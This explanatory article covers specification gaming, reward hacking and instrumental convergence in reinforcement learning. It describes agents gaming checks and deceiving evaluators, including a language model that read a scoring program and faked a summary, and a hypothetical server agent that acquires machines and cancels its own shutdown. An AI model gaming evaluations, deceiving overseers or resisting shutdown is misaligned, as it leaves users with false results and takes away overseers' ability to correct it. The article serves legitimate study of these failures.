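# Specification gaming and the difficulty of penalising every route to power in a reward function

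## Reward functions, proxies and power

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action of an artificial agent. Engineers set the agent's task by writing this rule, or having a program learn it from human judgements, and then train or build the agent to accumulate as many points as it can. Such training, called reinforcement learning, produced the programs that beat champions at board games and is part of training current language models. A well-known weakness is specification gaming, in which an agent scores highly in ways its designers did not intend. In the most worrying cases, the agent scores well by gaining control that nobody meant it to have. Researchers still disagree about how far a designer can prevent this by subtracting penalties from the reward.

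### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard version, which has six parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a distribution I over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function gives a numerical reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

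For example, an agent might maintain a company's servers. It starts the computing jobs that staff send to a queue, restarts whatever crashes and installs updates, earning 1 point for each job finished. The state includes the length of the queue and the condition of each machine, as well as how many machines the agent controls, which permissions it holds and whether staff have scheduled a shutdown. The agent's actions might include starting a job, restarting a machine or sending a purchase request to the finance department. The transition function consists of probabilities; for instance, restarting a crashed machine might revive it with probability 0.95 and fail with probability 0.05.

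A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, sometimes by giving a probability to each action. To compare two policies one needs a single number for a whole course of events. That number is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite even if the agent runs for ever, provided the rewards are bounded. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the return averaged over the chance events in the process. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on a policy that is not optimal, and that further training can then change the agent's behaviour abruptly.

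Suppose each step lasts an hour, γ is 0.9, and the server agent finishes one job an hour indefinitely. Its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the staff switch the agent off after three hours, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The return is lower only because the agent misses the jobs it would have finished later, as the calculation includes no penalty for the shutdown itself.

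### The true reward and the proxy

Besides finished jobs, the company wants correct results, a computing bill within budget and customers' data kept where it belongs. It also wants its staff to be able to take a machine away for any reason, including one they have not thought of yet. A reward function that expressed all of this would be the true reward, even if nobody had written it down, and perhaps nobody could. The function the engineers wrote, which gives 1 point per job, is a proxy reward because it stands in for the true one.

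According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a reward function is often just a proxy for the designer's intent, whether written by hand or learned, and in many domains no proxy can match the true reward perfectly. To learn a reward function, designers usually have people judge or compare an agent's results, then train a model to predict those judgements and use its predictions as the reward. The designer then doesn't have to write out every requirement, but Skalse and colleagues point out that a learned proxy can also overlook side effects or encourage the agent to seek power.

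Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that people had better make sure the purpose they give a machine "is the purpose which we really desire", a line the computer scientist Stuart Russell later quoted in Scientific American. Machines have since become more capable. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) distinguish the design of the learning algorithm from the design of the reward. When an agent finds a loophole, the algorithm has worked well but the reward was badly designed. They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weak algorithm that can't find it stays closer to what the designer intended.

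The server agent would probably follow the same pattern. A mediocre agent that earns 1 point per job learns little beyond restarting crashed machines, and the company is content. A better agent can also write a persuasive purchase request or work out how the permission system operates, and both help it finish jobs. The engineers have not changed the reward function, which was flawed from the start, but the flaw had no visible effect with the weaker agent.

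### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

"Power" has a broad meaning in this field, which includes control over people but is not limited to it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, following one of the main philosophical accounts of the term. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with nearly anything a person might want to do. Someone in physical restraints has very little power because most aims are harder to pursue that way. An action seeks power if it leads to states in which the agent has more of it. The paper also gives a formal measure, written POWER in capitals, which averages an agent's prospects over many possible reward functions.

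Permissions, like money, give an agent more options. An agent with read-only access to a computer system can look things up, while one with administrator rights can also install software, create accounts, move data and change the schedule. In a Markov decision process, adding an option that the agent can ignore never lowers the best return available to it, and for many goals raises that return.

Staying switched on is a more basic route to power. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent cannot leave. An agent that has been shut down has only one possible future, whatever its goal, while a running agent can usually choose among several.

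An agent needs some power to do its work. The company gave the server agent a machine and some permissions because it could not finish any jobs without them. The concern is excess power, so "route to power" here means a distinct course of action by which an agent could gain or keep more control than its task requires.

### What the server agent's reward leaves out

The server agent's reward function has one term, for finished jobs, and none for the number of machines, the breadth of the agent's permissions or a later shutdown. Two states that differ only in these respects earn the same reward for the same finished job, but they can differ greatly in value because they differ in what the agent can do next.

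Some invented figures, with γ again set to 0.9, illustrate the gap. Suppose that one hour without finishing any job is enough to obtain a second machine, to obtain administrator rights that end the waits for human approval and raise output to 1.5 jobs an hour, or to cancel a shutdown that the staff have planned for the end of the third hour. In the first three rows, no shutdown is planned.

| What the agent does | Points in each hour | Return |
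|---|---|---|
| Works steadily on one machine | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 10 |
| Obtains a second machine, then works | 0, 2, 2, 2, … | 18 |
| Obtains administrator rights, then works | 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, … | 13.5 |
| Works until the planned shutdown | 1, 1, 1, 0, … | 2.71 |
| Cancels the planned shutdown, then works | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 9 |

The agent gives up a point in the first hour and recovers it many times over, because two computers do more work than one. The advantage of the second machine comes from the transition function, so a designer will not find it by checking the reward function line by line.

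The result depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future. Steady work returns 1/(1 − γ), and a second machine returns 2γ/(1 − γ), so the machine is worth the lost hour only when γ is above 0.5. An agent with a low enough γ would leave the machine alone, but it would also skip any maintenance that brings no benefit until the next day. Making the agent short-sighted would therefore make it much less useful. The table also applies only if the agent can take the actions it lists. If the agent has no direct or indirect way to reach the shutdown schedule, the last row does not apply.

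### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's talk on the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists attempts to unplug it and breaks into other computers. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) shortens the argument: if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when switched off, then it has a reason to stay on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success for a wide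 range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving technology and reasoning, and protecting the agent's present goals from change.

Bostrom attached conditions to the argument that later retellings often omit. The argument for self-preservation needs a goal that extends some way into the future, which is the role that γ plays in the arithmetic above. Acquiring resources has to take little enough effort to be worthwhile, and competition with other powerful agents complicates matters in ways that Bostrom does not claim to understand fully. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to do so. However, a modest goal gives less protection than one might expect. An agent that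 has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as checking did not require it to give up anything it valued.

The thesis remains contested. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will therefore pursue it. Money helps with most people's goals, but few people rob banks, because they also care about fairness and the welfare of others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the argument from self-preservation needs substantial further assumptions to support a forecast of catastrophe. The objection has less force against the server agent as described, whose single-term reward leaves no other concern to hold it back, than against the assumption that real trained systems behave like pure maximisers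 of such a reward.

### A reward minus a list of penalties

The obvious repair is to write the missing concerns into the reward. The designer lists the events to prevent and subtracts a penalty term for each:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ₁c₁(s, a) − λ₂c₂(s, a) − …

Each c equals 1 when the listed event occurs and 0 otherwise, and each λ is the size of the penalty for that event. In the example, to deter the agent, the penalty must exceed 8 points for buying a second machine (the difference between 18 and 10), 3.5 points for obtaining administrator rights, and 6.29 points for cancelling the shutdown. A penalty of 10 points on each event therefore deters all three, and the agent goes back to steady work.

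So the method succeeds when the list is complete and the penalties are large enough, and both conditions are hard to meet. An hour that left the agent with ten machines would return 90 points, so a penalty of 10 would not deter it. An agent that rented a second machine, or ran its jobs on another department's computers, would have bought nothing and would incur no penalty. Omohundro saw the difficulty early, when discussing attempts to stop a system from improving itself: "There are a million ways to get around constraints." On Bostrom's account, we should expect such workarounds because a capable agent will predictably pursue the convergent aims, but may do so through actions that do not readily occur to people.

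A designer who tries to make the server agent safe by subtracting a list of penalties from its reward function R would have to foresee every route to power that the agent might find. The alternative is a single penalty on some quantity that rises along all of those routes, set so that it does not also penalise the agent for using the machines, permissions and operating hours that its work requires.

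## What counts as specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's homework. The teacher gives marks for right answers in the hope that students will learn the material, but the student gets the marks without learning it. Similarly, an agent that rents a second machine because its designer penalised only buying one follows the written rule but defeats its purpose.

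Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, use a two-part test to count cases in the output of language models. An action games the specification if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under an evaluation function. In one of their eight settings, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. A model that makes up a summary of the missing article passes the check and meets both parts of the test, but a model that records that the article was missing does not game the specification.

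### Whose intention, and which specification?

Developers and users would both object to an invented summary, but they do not always agree. For example, the firm that built the server agent may want it to log every action, while the company that uses it cares only about speed. If the agent skips the logging, only the developer would object. Under the test, an objection from either developers or users is enough, so the category is broad.

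*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, separates two phenomena by whose intention matters. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces behaviour that the developers would have preferred the reward function not to favour. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task that a user has set it in words, and the user's intention is the one that counts. Both occur when a model learns in training to write code that merely reproduces the expected test results, then does the same for a customer. Each can also occur without the other. A reward learned from human ratings may favour flattery, so that the model learns to flatter without cheating at any task. Training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it cheat even though no faulty reward reinforced the cheating, in which case repairing the reward function would not address the cause.

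The word "specification" is harder to apply when the instructions are in ordinary language. "Please fix this program" does not produce a score, as a reward function does. A model that deletes the tests the program fails has not done what the words literally ask, and if the user had added "don't cheat", the deletion would have contradicted the instructions. The definition fits only if the behaviour satisfies something else, such as an automatic check or a customer's rating. The two-part test avoids this problem because it refers to an evaluation function instead of the instruction. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could therefore still count exploits after explicitly telling the models not to use them. The instruction made exploits less frequent but did not eliminate them. If nobody evaluates the work and the user is not fooled, "disobedience" describes the behaviour better than "specification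 gaming".

Krakovna and colleagues also include the choice of training environment in a task's specification, along with the reward, so a simulated robot that exploits a bug in the simulator's physics is gaming the specification too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring is at fault from cases where the environment permits too much, because the first call for a new reward and the second for a bug fix. The border is fuzzy because the scoring rules and the environment together define the task.

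### Neighbouring concepts

The server agent can illustrate the concepts people most often confuse with specification gaming. The third row covers the case where the count of finished jobs is exactly what the company wants.

| Concept | Example | Score under the written reward | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Splits one job into ten trivial ones and earns 10 points | High | Missed |
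| Reward tampering | Edits the program that counts finished jobs | High | Missed |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Has learned to keep every machine responding, and goes on restarting machines that now pause to save results | High in training, low afterwards | Missed |
| Incompetence | Restarts the wrong machine and loses its jobs | Low | Missed |
| Legitimate ingenuity | Groups jobs that use the same data, so that more of them finish | High | Achieved |

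*Reward hacking* is the most common alternative name for specification gaming, but its meaning varies. *AI Finds A Way* treats the two terms as synonyms. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses reward hacking to cover both "reward gaming", where the agent exploits an error in the reward function, and reward tampering. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers use the term only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation function.

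*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid world in which an agent earns the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in a goal area. The agent could tamper with the reward function by changing the rule so that rocks count in its favour. It could also tamper with the function's input, in effect by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A self-driving car that found a bug in its GPS receiver and used it to appear to be at the destination would also be tampering with the input.

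Everitt and colleagues say that reward tampering excludes mere gaming of a reward function, yet they also class input tampering as a variety of gaming. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) calls tampering an advanced form of specification gaming, and Krakovna and colleagues list it among the challenges in solving specification gaming. The disagreement is partly about words, but the difference matters in practice because a better rule would stop an agent that exploits a bad one by splitting jobs, while an agent that can edit the counter can defeat even a perfect rule. Some cases fall in between, such as a traffic system imagined by Krakovna and colleagues that is rewarded for satisfying drivers' preferences and nudges drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. There is no clear line in this case between serving drivers' preferences and altering them.

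*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even when the reward is correct and nobody has interfered with it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed between episodes. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still steered skilfully round the obstacles, but it collected one negative reward after another, although it could observe those rewards. This differs from specification gaming, in which the agent scores well.

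*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation can occur together, when a developer specifies a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from it. One act can also count as both, relative to different measures. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* reports a speculation that sound training rewards taught language models to be persistent, and that this persistence later led them to cheat on users' tasks. If so, the cheating is goal misgeneralisation relative to the training reward and specification gaming relative to the user's tests.

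*Incompetence* fails by both measures. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This did less damage than its competent pursuit of the wrong goal, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced a master list of cases in 2018, reserves the term "specification gaming" for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Gaming usually takes some skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models without extra training in step-by-step reasoning sometimes made too little progress in the harder settings to have a chance of cheating. A low rate of gaming may therefore reflect either good behaviour or a lack of ability.

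### Hard cases

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that, according to Google Arts & Culture, a commentator double-checked the screens for a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Move 37 was not specification gaming, because the developers intended AlphaGo to win at Go by legal moves, and this was one. The two-part test gives that result only if "unintended" means contrary to what people wanted. If it meant merely unforeseen, Move 37 would count as specification gaming, because nobody at DeepMind had foreseen the move and it scored highly by helping to win the game.

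Tax avoidance raises a different difficulty. A company that opens a foreign subsidiary only to lower its tax bill may obey every line of the tax code, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* compares specification gaming to following the letter of the law but not its spirit. However, a legislature's members have different purposes, and it creates some tax reliefs deliberately. Someone who saves for a pension to get the relief is doing what the lawmakers hoped for. Suppose a company asks an AI agent for the lowest legal tax bill, and the agent finds the foreign scheme. The user is pleased and the developer may not mind, so the scheme passes the two-part test, even though the agent has gamed the tax code. An act counts as gaming only relative to a particular specification and the people whose purpose it served, and a test based only on what developers and users want leaves out other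 people, such as legislators.

Suppose an agent is told only to win a chess game against a much stronger program. It has access to the computer running the game, and it edits the file that records the position. Most people who ask for a win at chess mean a win by the rules. But programmers routinely edit such files to see how a chess engine handles a lost position, and a player who can't win normally might take an instruction that mentions only winning as an invitation to look for another way. Bondarenko and colleagues tested language models in a similar chess setting in 2025. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises their study for questionable prompting, little variation in the prompts and an imprecise definition of the property under test, and grades its evidence "weakly plausible". Varying the instruction would make the test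 more informative, because ambiguity can't explain the behaviour if an agent edits the file even after being asked to play by the rules.

The hardest case may be an instruction that the person giving it had not thought through. A manager tells the server agent to clear out old files and free some space, and the agent deletes last year's backups. Measured free space rises, but the manager had never thought about backups and so had no wish either to delete or to keep them. If asked beforehand, the manager would obviously have said to keep them, but in other cases the person would have had no settled view. The vaguer the instruction, the more a bad result reflects on the person who gave it rather than on the agent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that their own settings may contain ambiguities they missed, but reply that in most settings at least one model rarely took the exploit.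 That is fair evidence that the intended reading was available, though it doesn't prove that the other models recognised it and took the exploit anyway.

### Why no objective test separates good surprises from bad ones

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with AlphaGo's Move 37 at the desirable end and a robot arm that flips a block over instead of stacking it at the other. They admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* similarly describes reward hacking with the phrase "you kind of know it when you see it", and attributes slow progress on remedies to the lack of a formal definition.

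The concept is still meaningful, since hardly anyone disputes the cases at the two ends. But classifying a case requires knowing what somebody wanted, as well as having the written specification and a record of the agent's behaviour. Researchers who count cases have to decide in advance what would qualify in each setting, and their totals depend on those decisions.

To penalise specification gaming, a designer would need a rule that recognises it, and that rule would have to contain the intentions that the reward function left out. A penalty on surprising behaviour would be easy to write, but it would also discourage good solutions that people rarely consider. For example, a penalty on any move that a human would play less than once in a thousand times would have ruled out AlphaGo's Move 37.

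### Goodhart's law

Specification gaming belongs to a wider family of failures known from economics and public policy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which pursuing a proxy can break its link with the goal.

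*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In the simplest model, the proxy M is the goal G plus random error. If goal and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a candidate who scores 4 points above average on M will on average be only 2 points above average on G. Such a candidate is typically worse than the proxy score suggests, but still better on average than one picked at random.

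*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, when a server agent ran one machine, finishing more jobs meant it was more useful, but that may not be true once it has taken over ten.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not improve the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned reward model may score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

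*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. In a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The company with the foreign subsidiary is another example.

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* classifies specification gaming as extremal Goodhart and reward tampering as causal Goodhart. In specification gaming, the designer's intended strategy is only a local peak of the proxy reward, and the agent finds a higher peak elsewhere, as the boat in a racing game did by circling for points. Regressional error alone hardly counts as gaming, because the option with the higher score is still better on average. It is unclear where adversarial Goodhart fits in this mapping, since an adversary can exploit any gap between proxy and goal.

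*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial effects aside in 2022 on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their proxy. Later models are stronger. In one run of the task with the empty file, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, opened the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and wrote a fake summary to match. This was adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense if the model had an aim that conflicted with its developers' aims, but not if it had only learned a habit of producing whatever passes. A transcript of the run cannot show which explanation is correct, because both would lead to the same fake summary.

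## Cases from games, robots and simulated evolution

Specification gaming is decades older than language models. A 1984 article describes how Eurisko, a program that won a war-game tournament two years running, gained points by falsely listing itself as the author of high-value items. This is one of 62 cases in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, began in 2018. The cases differ in what the specification got wrong, which largely determines how the specification could be fixed.

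### Bonuses for progress

An agent rewarded only for success may make thousands of attempts without succeeding once, and so learn nothing. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, note that designers therefore often replace such a sparse reward with a dense one, which the agent also receives along the way. Adding rewards for intermediate progress is called reward shaping. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed guiding animals to complex behaviour through simple steps.

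One of the first recorded failures comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to the entry in Krakovna's list, the program earned reward for progress towards the goal but lost nothing for moving away, and it learned to ride in a stable loop. If the reward were one point per metre, a loop that took the bicycle 20 metres nearer the goal and 20 metres back would earn 20 points a lap, indefinitely. Deducting a point for each metre away from the goal would bring the total for a lap to zero. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the program to balance the bicycle and reach the goal.

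In a similar case, designers gave a footballing robot a bonus for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate to touch it as often as possible. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that also exploited a reward. The dolphin got fish for bringing litter to its handler, so it hid litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces to trade one at a time.

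The most famous case is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. OpenAI's researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they put the game in an internal benchmark (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The agent they trained found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

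The targets were part of the game's own scoring system. OpenAI had not added them to help its agent learn, although Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward. *AI Finds A Way* points out that game designers refine their scoring over years to guide human players, which doesn't make it a good signal for a learning program. A person playing a racing game already wants to win the race, so the targets only add interest, but the agent was rewarded only for hitting the targets.

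OpenAI did not report a corrected reward. It suggested having the agent imitate people playing the game, adding human feedback, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It warned that, with the last approach, an agent that had learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as unimportant where the stakes were much higher.

### Potential-based shaping

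Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add safely. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a rough estimate of how close that state is to success. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

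[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the run ends in a state with potential 0, or continues forever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount, and whichever policy was best before the change is still best after it.

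Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that did not have this form. Part of the result was older, and *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with a similar one in 1975.

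Some invented figures show what happens with an ordinary bonus. Suppose a race takes 60 steps, the prize for finishing is 100 points, and γ is 0.99. Discounted over 60 steps, the prize is worth about 55 points at the start. To speed up learning, the designer places targets worth 10 points each along the course, so that a boat hits one at the first step and another every five steps after that. A boat that circles instead can hit targets at the same rate without end, and its return is

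10 + 10γ⁵ + 10γ¹⁰ + … = 10/(1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 204

This is more than the prize would be worth even if the boat received it immediately. A boat that races properly hits 12 targets on the way, worth about 92 points after discounting, and the prize brings its total to about 147.

Suppose the designer removes the targets and sets the potential of each state to minus the number of steps left, which is −60 at the start and 0 at the finish. From the start, the agent gains 1.59 points for a step forward, gains 0.6 for waiting and loses 0.39 for a step backward. The bonuses guide the agent at every step, but they add up to 60 points over a whole run whatever it does.

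| What the boat does | Prize only | Prize and targets | Prize and potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the race | 55 | 147 | 115 |
| Circles for ever | 0 | 204 | 60 |

The designer could also keep the targets and raise the prize above 204, but unlike the potential-based bonus, this requires calculating a threshold that depends on the discount factor and on how fast a boat can hit targets. With a discount factor of 0.999, the prize would have to exceed about 2,004. If the designer had overlooked a lagoon that yields more reward, it would have to be higher still.

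Under the theorem, a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward, even if that reward is flawed. CoastRunners gave nothing for finishing, so adding such a bonus to its score would have left circling as the better policy. A good potential can also be hard to find. The ideal potential is each state's value under the best policy, because the agent then needs to look only one step ahead, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

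Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, rebuilt the boat race on a small grid. The agent earned 3 points whenever it entered an arrow tile moving clockwise, and the researchers separately measured how far it had travelled round the track. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to step back and forth on an arrow tile. One way to see the fault, according to the paper, is that the reward was not potential-based.

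### Outcomes described too loosely

Rewarding only the final result avoids the problem with bonuses, but the designer still has to describe that result correctly. In an experiment by Popov and colleagues in 2017, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it, which raised the bottom face to about the height it would have had on top of the blue block, assuming the two blocks were the same size.

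Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description, in which the red block's top face must also be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. The first condition alone rules out the flip. Nobody would think to tell a person which way up the block should be, so it is easy to leave this out of a robot's reward function.

The same mistake had appeared nine years earlier, in a 2008 experiment that evolved simulated creatures to jump. The experiment measured the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The creatures evolved a long vertical pole and flipped over, which raised that block without a jump. In both cases the designers tracked one part of a body and assumed that the rest would stay in its usual position.

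Other descriptions fail because they omit a requirement that seems too obvious to mention. GenProg, a program that repairs software by trial and error, had to fix a faulty sorting program. Its score depended on whether the output was in sorted order, so it made the program output an empty list, which counts as sorted. A simple fix is to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In a second case, GenProg's score came from comparing a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing. Rewording the test would not have helped much while GenProg could still delete the answers.

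Penalties can also have gaps of this kind. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wanted it to move around without bumping into things, so they rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its bumper sensors registered a collision. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. The owner had meant to penalise all collisions, but the penalty covered only those the sensors could register. The reward has the same form as the one that penalises the server agent for buying a second machine but not for renting one. The source is a social media post, so the details are hard to check.

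### Errors in a simulator

Many of the strangest cases come from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes varied copies of candidate designs, scores them and keeps the best. According to *AI Finds A Way*, researchers in this field mostly shared these stories informally until Joel Lehman and colleagues collected them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Krakovna's list takes the cases below from that collection. In each, the score was reasonable but the simulated physics had errors.

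| What the researchers wanted | What evolution produced |
|---|---|
| A controller that lands aircraft gently | Forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero, for a perfect score |
| Creatures that travel fast | Bodies that twitched, which built up small errors in the simulation until they moved at impossible speeds |
| Soft robots that walk | Bodies that sank into the floor between two time steps and gained free energy as it pushed them out |
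| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | All the atoms in the same place |

Evolution exploited the simulator's errors without needing to represent them or the simulator. A slight twitch that happened to add a little speed raised a design's score slightly, and the designs that inherited it twitched more. The usual fix is to correct the simulator's physics.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases are relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is a false assumption that the designer never examined. Someone who builds a system to direct city traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable enough agent might find one. The analogy is fair, although a real exploit may be much harder to discover. A simulated creature can easily try millions of bodies, but people would soon notice a traffic system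 that experimented as freely on a real city.

In a 2019 experiment with a simulated game of hide-and-seek, a penalty that stopped one exploit did not prevent others. Without an explicit penalty for leaving the play area, the hiding agents in rare cases learned to pick up a box and run away with it endlessly. Even with the penalty, seeking agents found that they could stand on a box and "surf" on it to where the hiders were, or launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The hiders used a fault in the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area.

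### A deceived human judge

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from human judgements. In one task, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object while people watched through a camera. Krakovna and colleagues describe how the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object.

The agent did not need a concept of deception to learn this behaviour. The evaluators approved of clips in which the hand seemed to be holding the object, so the learned reward rose for such clips, and training reinforced whatever movements produced them. From the camera's position, a well-placed hand looked the same as a real grasp, and placing the hand was easier to learn than grasping.

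Krakovna and colleagues say that additional feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit an inaccurate reward model. This works when the evaluators can see the mistake. More judgements from the same camera angle would probably have reinforced the false grasp, whereas a second camera would have exposed it.

Sometimes the evaluators are right and the error comes from the model that predicts their judgements. In a 2018 study of learned rewards for Atari games, the model rewarded shots that barely missed a spider and movements that looked like grabbing a key but didn't succeed. In 2019, a robot had to push an object onto a marker, and a program trained on pictures of success assessed whether it had succeeded. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that made the program output a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The training pictures included no failures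 of that kind.

### A corrupted observation

Leike and colleagues also built a garden environment, in which an agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their tiles. At each step, every watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The designers want the agent to keep the plants watered, but it earns points for the number of plants that *appear* to be watered. If the agent steps into a cell containing a bucket, the bucket covers its head and it sees every plant as watered. It therefore gets the maximum reward by staying there while the real plants dry out.

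Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. The researchers trained each one 20 times from different random starting points, for a million steps each time, and left out the worst quarter of the runs. They also measured how many plants were actually watered, a figure the agents never saw. This makes the result more solid than most entries in a catalogue, because it records both the high reward and the poor outcome. However, the researchers put the bucket there on purpose, so the experiment shows that standard algorithms will use such an exploit when one is available, but not how often ordinary tasks contain one.

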